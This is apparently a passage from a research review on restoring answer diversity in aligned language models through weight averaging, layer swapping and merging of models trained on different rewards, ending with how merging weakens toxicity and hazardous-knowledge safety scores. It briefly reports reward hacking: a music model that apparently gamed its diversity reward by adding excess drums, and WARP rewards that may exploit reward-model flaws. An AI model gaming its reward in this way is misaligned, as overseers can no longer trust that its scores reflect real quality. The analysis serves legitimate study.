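The first term inside the brackets grows with the average error, and the second grows with how unevenly the model's successes are spread across problems. Raising the temperature made the spread more even but increased the average error. Merging reduced both the unevenness and the error. The late checkpoint did not reach the pass@k of the final merged model at any temperature tested (up to 1.6). Hu and colleagues' diversity test lacks this kind of comparison.

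The merged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data than either checkpoint. Dang and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified setting with several equally good strategies. The trained model uses only one of them unless there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, in which case the good strategies keep their original relative probabilities. Reinforcement learning of this kind can't create variety among good answers, so the starting model must already have it.

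They repeated the test on a more general task by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 worked solutions in mathematics, science and code. Averaging the weights of the final checkpoint with those from the third of five passes again raised both pass@1 and pass@k on AIME 2024. That competition has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. These results all come from problems with a correct answer, so they don't show whether stories or suggestions would become more varied.

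Zheng and colleagues trained two models from the same SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding one for solving programming problems at the first attempt and the other for solving them at least once in eight attempts. On 454 problems with 200 samples each, interpolating between their weights gave a smooth tradeoff between pass@1 and pass@100. Extrapolating well beyond either model lowered both scores.

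Merges at different values of λ also solved different problems. Of 203 hard problems, 38 were solvable at every setting, 94 at none, and 71 at only some. Zheng and colleagues therefore took 200 samples from each of five models along the line. On the hard problems, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 samples was right was 5.4% higher than with 1,000 samples from a single original model. They treat the experiment only as supporting evidence, because the two models also differed in their stage of training. Someone with several base-aligned merges could pool their answers in the same way, although nobody seems to have tried this on open-ended prompts.

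### Why a merge can beat both originals

Hu and colleagues attribute their results to the shape of the loss. In their account, alignment moves a model into a *sharp minimum*, where the loss is low but rises quickly if the weights change slightly. The pretrained model sits in a broader, flatter region, and interpolation moves the aligned model back towards it. Other researchers have linked flat regions to better calibration and better results on new data. But Hu and colleagues did not measure how sharp or flat the loss is around their models, and they acknowledge having no formal theory of why merged models outperform both originals. Wortsman and colleagues also left the shape of the loss in their experiments as an open problem.

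The second explanation is *Bayesian model averaging*. A Bayesian forecaster averages the predictions of many sets of weights, counting each according to how well it fits the data and prior beliefs. This average is less confident than a typical single model, and Hu and colleagues suggest that a merge approximates it. The comparison is loose because a merge is one model whose weights lie on a line between those of two others, and those two were trained for different goals, so they are not two plausible answers to the same statistical question.

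A simpler explanation assumes only that interpolation averages the two models' logits. Mixing a confident model with a less confident one lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the first was overconfident. The mixture can also be more accurate than either model if they make different mistakes. Suppose the right answer is A. The base model gives A 40%, B 45% and C 15%, and the aligned model gives A 45%, B 5% and C 50%. Both models choose the wrong answer, but their geometric average at λ = 0.5 gives A 50%, B 18% and C 32%. Wortsman and colleagues tested image classifiers in which only the last layer changed, so averaging weights was the same as averaging outputs. They found signs that complementary predictions like these were the key to the gains.

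Averaging the two models' logits at the same λ could distinguish between these accounts. If complementary mistakes are the cause, the averaged logits should match or beat the merge on accuracy and calibration, as they did for quality on MT-Bench. If the merge did clearly better, the explanation would have to involve its position in the space of weights. Hu and colleagues' models are all public, so anyone with enough memory to load both versions could run this test.

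## Replacing some layers of the aligned model with base layers

Weight interpolation moves every part of the aligned model the same fraction of the way back towards the base model. If alignment reduced diversity mainly by changing certain layers, it would make more sense to restore the base weights in only those layers. The result is still a single model, the same size as the original, and building it takes no training.

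### What a layer does

All these models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 in LLaMA 2 7B. In each layer, *attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a *feed-forward network* processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector and the *output head* turns it into logits.

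Every layer therefore reads and updates the same running vector. A layer from one model can work inside another if both use that vector in the same way. A base model and its aligned version mostly do, because the aligned version started as a copy of the base model.

The loss of diversity seems to come from the model's weights rather than the format of its answers. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Olmo 3 Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell by 8 to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, but on nearly every task the answers stayed as similar to one another as before.

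It is less clear which weights are responsible for the loss of diversity. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that language models work in four stages with fuzzy boundaries, and that the earliest layers join neighbouring tokens into meaningful units. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a paper about models for data tables, summarises the other three stages: the next layers build features of the text's meaning, later ones turn these into plausible next tokens, and the last ones settle the final distribution. On this account, alignment could remove alternatives either while the model gathers candidate tokens or while it settles the final distribution.

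Post-training changes the middle layers of a model. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy from layer to layer in mathematics models. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 by layer 10. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 until between layers 15 and 20. The trained model therefore settled on its next token later, so narrow answers need not come from the network narrowing its options early.

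### Choosing a block with random digits and letters

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replace one unbroken block of the aligned model's layers with the corresponding layers of the base model. They call this method *Selective Layer Restoration* (SLR). Using a single block keeps the search small, because a 28-layer model has only 406 possible blocks but over 268 million possible sets of layers.

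Judging hundreds of hybrids on stories would still take too many resources, so they use a substitute task. The model gets a prompt such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]", with an instruction to reply with nothing else. There are 20 prompts for digits and 20 for letters. The program reads the probabilities of the first token directly, so it doesn't need to sample answers.

For a prompt *x* with a set *V* of valid answers, the quality score is the total probability of a valid answer:

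$$Q(x) = \sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x)$$

The diversity score is the entropy of the valid answers after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one:

$$D(x) = -\sum_{v \in V} \tilde{P}(v \mid x) \log \tilde{P}(v \mid x), \qquad \tilde{P}(v \mid x) = \frac{P(v \mid x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here is an invented distribution for the digits 0 to 5:

| First token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
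| Probability | 3% | 6% | 12% | 48% | 24% | 3% | 4% |
| Rescaled | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 50% | 25% | 3.1% | – |

The validity is 0.96 and the entropy is 1.34. The digits 3 and 4 each contribute 0.347 to the entropy, 2 contributes 0.260, 1 contributes 0.173, and 0 and 5 contribute 0.108 each. A model that always answered 3 would have a validity of 1 and an entropy of 0, while one that chose uniformly among the six digits would have an entropy of log 6, or 1.79.

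Zhang and colleagues choose the block with the highest average entropy among those that keep at least 90% of the aligned model's validity. The search takes 30 minutes to an hour on one A100 GPU. Counting layers from 0, it picked layers 12 to 17 for Llama 3.1 8B (6 of 32 layers), 12 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B (16 of 28) and 17 to 27 for Gemma 2 9B (11 of 42). None of the three aligned models was on the frontier for this task, meaning that for each one, some hybrid was at least as good on both scores and better on one.

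The task takes little compute because only one token is evaluated, but for the same reason a hybrid could pass it and still ramble or fail to stop.

### Poems, stories and jokes

The main test used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 32 outputs per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded quality, and embedding distance measured diversity. Averaged over the three tasks and three models, SLR raised diversity by 42.5% and lowered quality by 2.1%. Zhang and colleagues report that plain weight averaging raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%.

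The full results match the SLR figures but give about 24% and 7% for averaging. A copying error may explain part of the difference, since one of Gemma's averaging scores matches one of Qwen's SLR scores to the last digit. Qwen's diversity scores for poems are also identical to its scores for stories under all three methods, so one of those rows is probably wrong. Neither problem changes the ranking. Much of the 42.5% gain comes from Qwen's jokes, whose diversity doubled from a very low level. The median gain over the nine combinations was 34%.

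The results are more impressive at a higher temperature. With both models at *T* = 1.5, SLR was again about 42% more diverse than the aligned model, with practically the same average quality. All the tests used *min-p* sampling, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one and so prevents most of the gibberish that high temperatures cause. This makes raising the temperature a stronger alternative to SLR than it usually would be. On Gemma's poems, the aligned model at *T* = 1.5 beat SLR at *T* = 1 on both diversity and quality, so it makes sense to raise the temperature when using SLR too. Zhang and colleagues tried only these two temperatures, so the aligned model might match SLR at an even higher one.

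### Questions with many right answers

The gains were larger on 40 questions such as "Name a national park in the United States", each answered 128 times. In the printed examples, the aligned Llama answered Yellowstone all eight times, while the hybrid named eight different parks. On average, the entropy of the correct answers rose by 112.7%, and the share of all known correct answers that appeared at least once rose by 169.5%. *Precision*, the share of answers that were correct, fell by only 1.8%.

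For all three families, the hybrids gave more varied correct answers at *T* = 1 than the aligned models did at *T* = 1.5, so temperature does not explain this result. Asking the aligned models for variety, by requesting four answers with probabilities, came closer to matching SLR than raising the temperature did. With this prompt, the aligned Qwen covered 24.8% of the known answers, slightly more than the 22.6% that SLR reached with the ordinary prompt, at the same precision. SLR did better than this prompt on Llama and Gemma, and combining the two gave the most variety on all three families.

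To check that the choice of block matters, Zhang and colleagues also restored the same number of layers at the start or end of the stack.

| Model | Measure | Aligned | First layers restored | Last layers restored | Chosen block restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | 98.6% | 97.0% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| | Entropy | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 2.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Precision | 99.9% | 97.4% | 69.5% | 97.8% |
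| | Entropy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Precision | 99.4% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| | Entropy | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 1.83 |

*Results on open-ended questions, from* Zhang and colleagues.

Restoring the first layers did almost nothing for variety. Restoring the last ones added some but produced more wrong or unusable answers.

In the Qwen row, the chosen block runs from layer 12 to layer 27, the final layer, so it is identical to the last 16 layers. By the paper's definitions, the final two columns therefore describe the same model, yet one lists a precision of 97.8% and the other 69.5%. The paper may misstate the block, or the control may have differed in an unmentioned way. Either way, only Llama and Gemma provide usable evidence that the last layers are the wrong ones to restore.

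### Mathematics

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing middle or deep layers sharply lowers accuracy on GSM8K. SLR is probably less harmful because it replaces an aligned middle layer with a base layer that does nearly the same job.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions from each model for each of 100 GSM8K problems. SLR raised pass@64 from 66.3% to 94.7% for Llama, from 72.6% to 90.5% for Qwen and from 26.3% to 84.2% for Gemma. Plain averaging reached 80.0%, 76.8% and 44.2%, respectively. Pass@1 also rose with SLR, for example from 1.1% to 21.2% for Gemma.

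These numbers make the method look better than it is, because the team picked problems that the aligned model had got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. Suppose two models each solve 90% of all problems but fail on different ones. Each will look far better than the other when tested only on the other's failures. The test shows that the hybrids can find solutions that the aligned models rarely reach, but not that they are better at mathematics overall. They may fail on some problems that the aligned models normally solve.

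### Was the averaging baseline fair?

In the paper's averaging formula, the coefficient α is the base model's share. Its value was chosen using the same digit-and-letter task and is 0.85 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma. Taken literally, the formula makes the averaged Llama and Gemma mostly base model, with mixing weights λ of 0.15 and 0.10.

The coefficients make much more sense as the aligned model's share than as the base model's. The averaged Llama had nearly the same precision as the aligned model (98.1% against 98.6%), and its poems were hardly more varied (0.153 against 0.144). By contrast, when Hu and colleagues merged the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a base share of just 10% lowered the IFEval score by 34 points. Qwen fits this reading too, since its even split would then contain the most base weight, and it lost by far the most quality (20% on poems and 15% on stories).

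If so, the baseline for Llama and Gemma was an aligned model with a small proportion of base weights mixed in, and its modest gains in diversity are to be expected. SLR still beat it on both diversity and quality in six of the nine creative-writing comparisons, so it does have an advantage over those particular averages. Testing whether SLR beats averaging in general would require comparing averages across the full range of λ with SLR models that replace blocks of different lengths.

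Zhang and colleagues did not run IFEval or any similar test, which is a larger gap. Their tests on poems, short factual answers and school mathematics might not reveal a loss of instruction-following. Knowledge questions did not reveal one in Hu and colleagues' merges. The rule for choosing the block also allows a 10% drop in compliance with a very simple instruction.

### Aligned layers below, base layers above

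Sumita and colleagues use a simpler design that switches between the models only once. Layers 1 to *i* come from the aligned model and all the layers above come from the base model, so a higher *i* means that more of the combined model is aligned. They expected the lower layers to control variety of wording and the upper layers to control variety of meaning, partly because earlier work on LLaMA 2 had found word meanings in the lower layers and next-token prediction in the higher ones.

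They built a hybrid for every possible cut in the versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7B parameters, and sampled ten outputs for each of 500 inputs per task. As *i* rose, diversity of meaning generally moved from the base model's level to the aligned model's. Nearly every hybrid produced outputs more diverse in meaning than the aligned model's.

The comparison with temperature uses hypervolume, the area that a method's settings dominate:

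| Diversity measure, model and task | Hybrids | Base, varying temperature | Aligned, varying temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, LLaMA 2, translation | 43.8 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| Wording, LLaMA 2, summaries | 26.0 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Wording, Qwen 2.5, translation | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wording, Qwen 2.5, summaries | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meaning, LLaMA 2, translation | 17.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Meaning, LLaMA 2, summaries | 10.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
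| Meaning, Qwen 2.5, translation | 11.5 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Meaning, Qwen 2.5, summaries | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

*Hypervolume in thousandths, from* Sumita and colleagues.

The zeros exaggerate how poorly the models did, because the reference point combines the lower diversity and the lower quality of the two original models at *T* = 1, and a setting adds area only if it beats both. The aligned Qwen was also at a disadvantage without its chat template, so its zeros are weak evidence of how it performs in normal use. The LLaMA 2 hybrids clearly win on every measure, while the Qwen hybrids win on wording but only tie with the base model on meaning.

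The larger concern is that the team scored quality only on translation and summaries, where people seldom want ten different answers. On stories, where variety is most useful, 25 of the 31 LLaMA 2 hybrids had more varied wording than either original model, and some Qwen hybrids had more varied meaning than the base model. That could be real variety, but damaged text would produce the same pattern.

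Sumita and colleagues then reversed the order, putting base layers below and aligned layers above. These hybrids had significantly less varied wording at 27 to 30 of the 31 cuts in LLaMA 2 and at 22 to 26 of the 27 cuts in three of the four Qwen tasks, but at only 9 in the fourth, translation. In every setting, some reversed hybrids had less varied wording than even the aligned model.

This is decent evidence that the order affects diversity of wording, but weaker evidence that it affects diversity of meaning, which mostly rises with the number of base layers in both orders. Comparing the two orders at the same cut doesn't separate the effect of the base layers' position from the effect of their number. With 28 layers and a cut after the seventh, the original order has 21 base layers and the reversed order has 7. A better test would move a block of fixed length up and down the stack, as the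 team suggests. Zhang and colleagues' controls are a small version of this.

### Do the last layers help or hurt?

The two papers agree that base layers at the bottom of the stack add little variety of meaning on their own, but they seem to disagree about the top. Zhang and colleagues lost a good deal of precision when they restored the last layers of Llama and Gemma, while all of Sumita and colleagues' hybrids have base layers at the top. On Qwen the two papers may hardly differ, because if the printed block is right, the SLR version has the same 28 layers as the Sumita hybrid with a cut after the twelfth layer.

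One difference is the prompt. With a chat template, the upper layers have to turn an instruction into a correctly formatted reply that stops at the right point, which base layers were not trained to do. With plain text ending in "Translation:", a base model only has to continue the text. Sumita and colleagues also stop generation at either model's end marker, so a hybrid that produces the base model's marker still stops.

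The quality measures also differ. An answer to "Name a national park" is right or wrong, whereas a translation score falls gradually as the text gets worse. Even in the Sumita experiments, LLaMA 2's quality generally fell as more of the upper layers came from the base model.

The parts after the last layer may matter too. Sumita and colleagues took the final normalisation and output head from the base model, so the top base layers fed into the parts they were trained with. SLR as defined replaces only layers, so a base layer feeds into an aligned output head. Nobody has tested how much this mismatch degrades the output. The choice of models could also contribute, since LLaMA 2 is older than the Llama model used in the SLR tests.

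*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives some support to the prompt explanation. It tested how a 28-layer model processes an instruction not to use a certain word. When the word was a very likely continuation, its probability was about 0.93 without the instruction. The instruction lowered this to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but only to 0.86 when it failed. The successes and failures separated only in layers 22 to 27. If instructions take effect that late, base layers at the top would be especially bad at following them. However, the method reads each layer through the output head, so it can miss earlier processing that does not yet favour a particular word.

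Evidence from other methods is mixed. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied internal activations from the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time, for 80 pairs of better and worse answers. The middle layers had the largest effect on the preference for better answers, and the early and late layers had little. This fits the choice of blocks in SLR, but the study covers only one small model and measures preference, not diversity. A follow-up regression also singled out layer 8 with a negative coefficient, meaning that larger differences between the models went with smaller gains, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's interpretation.

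In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point to the last layers instead. They deliberately overtrained a 4B model with 32 passes through the same mathematics data, which cut its average token entropy to 0.024, compared with 0.184 after two passes. They averaged it equally with the base model, then restored the base values of the few neurons that contributed most to its overconfident tokens. Entropy at those tokens rose noticeably. The reset neurons clustered in the last several layers, especially in the parts of attention that store information about earlier tokens. The scoring may exaggerate the role of those parts, because it adds up their contributions over all earlier positions but counts most other parts at only one position.

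Resetting neurons allows more precise changes than swapping whole layers, but this version did not preserve quality. Average accuracy over eight tests fell from 10.0% to 5.4%. After reinforcement learning, the edited model reached 17.5%, compared with 14.9% for the overtrained model given the same training. The edit is therefore useful before more training, but not for making a finished model more varied.

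## Averaging models trained on different rewards

Merging an aligned model with its base version may weaken instruction-following. Another option is to average several aligned models trained on different rewards. This also produces a single model, but someone has to train those models first, whereas base and aligned versions are often available to download.

### Rewarded soups

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) developed the basic recipe in *Rewarded soups*. They make one copy of an instruction-tuned model for each reward and use reinforcement learning to train each copy on its own reward alone. The final model is a weighted average of the copies:

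$$\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the copy trained on reward *i*, and $w_i$ is its share. After training, developers can try many combinations of shares on sample prompts and keep the one that suits a given user. The usual alternative is to train on a blend of rewards, such as 70% completeness and 30% factual accuracy, but every new blend needs another training run, while a soup of two rewards needs only two runs in total.

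The method assumes that averaging the weights does at least as well on every reward $R_k$ as averaging the copies' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i w_i\,R_k(\theta_i)$$

Suppose one copy scores 0.8 for completeness and 0.2 for accuracy, and the other scores the reverse. An equal average meets this condition if it scores at least 0.5 on both. Ramé and colleagues also make the stronger assumption that the averages lie on the Pareto frontier of what the same kind of training can achieve. An average that scored 0.6 on both rewards would violate this assumption if training on the blended reward reached 0.7 on both.

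A model with a single parameter shows why the stronger assumption is plausible. If the two rewards are $-(\theta-\theta_1)^2$ and $-(\theta-\theta_2)^2$, each is highest at its own copy's value. The blend that gives the second reward a share μ is highest where its derivative is zero, at $\theta = (1-\mu)\theta_1 + \mu\theta_2$. Averaging the weights therefore gives the same model as training on the averaged reward. With many parameters, the best model for a blend can lie off the straight line, because one reward may depend heavily on a parameter that hardly affects the other. Ramé and colleagues prove that both assumptions hold approximately for a class of quadratic rewards, a simplification they justify only for weights that stay close together.

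Their main experiments on text used LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, after instruction tuning. For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy. The soups beat a straight line between the two copies' scores. Their frontier had much the same shape as the one from a series of training runs on blended rewards, but the soups needed only two runs. The team measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, so smaller is better, unlike the hypervolumes earlier in this report. On news, the blended runs were ahead, with 0.340 against 0.367 for the soups. On summaries of Reddit posts, the soups were slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186.

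### Where variety could come from

None of these text rewards was for variety, and the experiments did not measure it. The copies all started from an instruction-tuned model, so they had already lost whatever variety that tuning removed. Averaging them is unlikely to bring it back if they put most of their probability on the same answers. For example, if one copy makes Boston 100 times as likely as Chicago and another makes it 25 times as likely, averaging their logits equally makes it 50 times as likely.

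Averaging two models can give more varied answers than either model alone if they favour different answers. Suppose one model gives Boston 97%, Seattle 2% and Chicago 1%, and the other has the Boston and Seattle figures swapped. Averaging their logits gives Boston and Seattle about 48% each. In the simplified setting of Dang and colleagues, a training run without a KL penalty settles by chance on one of several equally good strategies, so separate runs could end up favouring different answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether averaging such runs restores variety.

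A more dependable approach is to include a model whose outputs are known to be varied, either because its training rewarded variety or because it has changed less from the starting model. Dang and colleagues averaged an early checkpoint, which had changed less, with a late one and recovered almost all of the lost pass@k.

### A quality model and a diversity model for music

The direct test of a parent model trained for variety was done on music rather than text, in *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* (Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses a model based on Google's MusicLM, which turns a written description into a short piece of music by predicting sound tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts text.

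Developers often improve such models with *classifier-free guidance* (CFG). The model reads the user's prompt *x* and a negative prompt $x^-$, here "Bad audio quality.", and the program combines the two sets of logits:

$$h_{\text{CFG}} = \gamma\,h(x) + (1-\gamma)\,h(x^-)$$

With γ = 3, guidance pushes the output away from what the negative prompt would produce. Its formula is the same as DeRa's with λ above 1, but it uses one model with two prompts instead of two models. Guidance improves quality, but it doubles the computation and makes the pieces generated for one prompt more alike.

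Cideron and colleagues trained copies of the model to reproduce the guided predictions without guidance. They added a reward for variety, multiplied by a coefficient β. They calculated this reward as the embedding distance between two pieces generated for the same prompt. They used the copy trained with β = 0 as the quality model and the one trained with β = 15 as the diversity model.

As the diversity model's share rose, measured diversity increased roughly linearly, while quality stayed above a linear interpolation between the two parent models. An equal-weight average of the two models also outperformed models trained with intermediate values of β. Unlike merging, raising the quality model's temperature did not significantly increase diversity.

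Listeners then compared five systems. They rated quality on 100 prompts and diversity on 50, with three raters for each prompt.

| Equal average compared with | Preferred for quality | Judged more diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 28% |
| Original model with guidance | 51% | 57% |
| Quality model | 52% | 58% |
| Diversity model | 61% | 32% |

*Share of comparisons won by the average, counting ties as half, from Cideron and colleagues.*

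The averaged model kept the quality model's quality, but its gain in diversity was modest. With 150 ratings per comparison, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so 57% is weak evidence that the averaged model differs from the guided model. Listeners also rated the averaged model's diversity closer to that of the quality model than to that of the diversity model. They judged the diversity model more diverse than the quality model in 79% of comparisons.

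The automatic measure probably overstates how varied the diversity model's outputs are. The model scored higher than the original on this measure, but listeners judged the two equally diverse. Cideron and colleagues suspect that the model learned to exploit the reward, for example by adding too many background drums.

This affects whether a diversity model is worth training. The team also averaged the quality model with the original model, which requires one training run instead of two. On the automatic measures, this merge beat the original model with guidance but did worse than the average of the quality and diversity models. Listeners never rated it, but since they found the original and diversity models equally varied, it might have done about as well on diversity as the other merge. The diversity model did have better quality than the original, winning 58% of those comparisons, which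 is a reason to use it in the average instead.

### WARP: average, then move back towards the start

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used weight averaging to get a higher reward from a language model for a given distance from its starting point. (Alexandre Ramé led this project as well as *Rewarded soups*.) They trained Gemma 7B, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to give answers that a reward model scored highly. WARP has three steps:

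1. Each training run has the usual KL penalty, but the reference model is a moving average of the run's own weights instead of the fixed SFT model. At every training step, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the current model, so the restriction loosens gradually.
2. Two or more runs start from the same weights and see the prompts in different orders. SLERP then merges the changes that the runs made.
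3. Linear interpolation moves the merged model back towards its starting point, with λ as the merged model's share.

The choice of SLERP matters here, although it made little difference when Hu and colleagues merged base and aligned models. Ramé and colleagues found that the full weights from different runs point in almost the same direction, but the changes each run made to the weights are nearly at right angles, so a straight-line average shrinks those changes considerably. In the tests, the straight-line average lowered the KL distance from the starting model, while SLERP earned a higher reward at a slightly greater distance. An ordinary average of aligned models, as in a rewarded soup, may therefore undo some of the alignment even without WARP's last step.

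That last step is the most similar to mixing with a base model. As λ falls, the KL distance shrinks almost in proportion, but the reward falls more slowly at first. The resulting models had a higher reward than checkpoints from ordinary training at the same KL distance. Merging more runs, up to the five tested, improved this tradeoff further. Interpolating a single run back to its starting point gave a much smaller gain, and averaging several late checkpoints from that run did not help.

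WARP can repeat the process, starting from the model at λ = 0.3. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, a single run with the moving reference scored 0.07. The first round of WARP scored 0.13 and the third scored 0.18, after which the scores stopped improving. These comparisons matter because the reward model is reliable only near the SFT model, and a high reward far from it may come from exploiting the reward model's flaws.

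Most of these runs used the same reward. In one experiment with different rewards, Ramé and colleagues merged a model trained with a penalty on long answers with one trained without it. The merge reduced the excess length and improved the trade-off between reward and KL distance.

### What KL distance reveals about diversity

A model with zero KL distance from its starting point has the same distribution of answers, and so the same diversity. Moving a model back towards its starting point should therefore restore variety that reinforcement learning removed. As with DeRa, the starting point is normally the SFT model, so this does not restore variety lost during SFT.

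At larger distances, KL is an unreliable guide to diversity. Suppose the starting model gives Boston and Chicago 45% each and Seattle and Denver 5% each. A trained model that always answers Boston has a KL distance of log(1/0.45), or 0.80, from the starting model. Another that gives Seattle and Denver 45% each and Boston and Chicago 5% each has a distance of 1.76. The second model is further from the starting model but just as varied, while the first has no variety left. Distances in the WARP experiments were much larger. Some comparisons of settings were at around 65, and the cut-off for training runs was 200.

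Ramé and colleagues measured diversity in an appendix. They sampled pairs of answers at a temperature of 0.9 and scored their similarity with BLEURT, a neural network that compares the meaning of texts. Similarity rose strongly with KL distance, both during training and along the interpolation back to the starting model. WARP therefore probably gives a better reward at the same level of diversity, provided that merged and ordinary models are about equally varied at the same KL distance. The team did not plot reward against diversity, which would have confirmed or refuted this. Answers also grew longer as KL distance increased, which could have affected the similarity scores.

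### The missing test on language models

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents *DARLING*, a method that rewards a language model for both diversity and quality during training. On NoveltyBench, its 8B and 70B models gave more distinct answers with higher reward scores than models from standard reinforcement learning, across a range of temperatures. A model that already does well on both may need merging less.

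Merging looks more useful for the diversity-trained model in *Creative Priming* (2026). Its reward multiplies a quality score by a diversity score and a third term called deviation. The model gave very varied answers, but its quality score was 77.3, compared with 90.5 for the reference model. Retraining with higher exponents on the quality score, up to 2 instead of 1, did not resolve the trade-off. An obvious next experiment would be to average this model with one trained only for quality.

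No published study appears to have averaged a diversity-trained language model with a quality-trained one. Sumita and colleagues write that no earlier merging method aimed specifically at output diversity, but they overlook the music experiment and Dang and colleagues' work on checkpoints.

Related experiments give mixed hints about what would happen. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) merged two models that reason about images, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. With linear interpolation and SLERP, performance mostly moved steadily from one original model's level to the other's, so merging achieved little more than a compromise. If diversity and quality behaved like this, merging would still let users adjust the balance between them, but it might do no better than taking some answers from each original model.

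The evidence on instruction-following is more encouraging. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged models trained for different tasks using TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between the rest before averaging. Instruction-following scores fell by 17.7 to 35.6% when the original models were trained with SFT, but changed by between −4.6% and +0.4% when they were trained with reinforcement learning. A diversity model and a quality model would probably both be trained with reinforcement learning, so averaging them might avoid the large losses that occur when merging with a base model.

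### Weight averaging in released models

Developers already average weights in models they release, though their stated aim is to improve ability, not variety. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a reasoning model that combines three checkpoints, weighted 30%, 30% and 40%. Reinforcement learning had improved the model's use of tools and company documents but slightly weakened its competition mathematics. The final merge therefore gave 30% to the checkpoint from before that training, to recover some of the mathematical ability. This resembles the last step of WARP, but the report includes no measure of how varied the model's answers are.

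According to *Introducing Gemma 3*, Google also used merging in both the pretraining and post-training of Gemma 3, alongside distillation and reinforcement learning, and the combination improved performance in areas such as mathematics. The aligned Gemma 3 models that Hu and colleagues averaged with their base versions were therefore probably already merged.

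## What happens to safety behaviour when the models are mixed

Alignment also trains a model to turn down dangerous requests, and mixing the base model back in could undo part of that training. Safety here covers three things: refusing harmful requests, avoiding toxic text such as slurs, and lacking hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. None of these guarantees the others. A model may know how to make a poison and refuse to explain it, or refuse every dangerous request and still put a bigoted joke into a harmless story.

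*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) checked 91,090 answers to harmful prompts for refusals and also ran them through Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe text. The two checks disagreed on 9,653 answers, more than a tenth. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) scores a model's ability to recognise harm separately from its refusals. It trained one copy of a small Gemma 3 model to grade how harmful a prompt is and another to refuse harmful prompts, then averaged the two. It warns that refusal can overwrite recognition in a merge.

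### The ToxiGen and WMDP scores

Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests, ToxiGen and WMDP, on their merges of base and aligned weights. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some of them hateful. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
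|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (aligned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

*Scores in percent, from Hu and colleagues. Higher is safer on ToxiGen, and lower is safer on WMDP.*

Giving the base model 10% of the weight lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points and Qwen's by 25. The same setting lowered Gemma's IFEval score by only one point, so safety needs to be tested separately from instruction-following.

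It is less clear what the ToxiGen scores measure, because the paper calls the test one of "generative toxicity" but does not explain the scoring. Hu and colleagues used the LM Evaluation Harness, a common testing program. In its standard ToxiGen task, the model answers yes or no to whether a statement is hateful. The scores fit that format, since Gemma gets exactly 43.2 at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Four different models would be very unlikely to write toxic text at exactly the same rate, but they would get identical scores if they all gave the same answer to every statement.

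If this is right, the test measures how well a model labels hateful statements when asked, so it is weak evidence about how often a merge writes such statements itself, and even weaker evidence about refusals. The format could also explain the sudden drop just below λ = 1, because a small shift in the logits can flip many yes-or-no answers at once. Using the chat template for the aligned model but not for the merges could also cause the drop.

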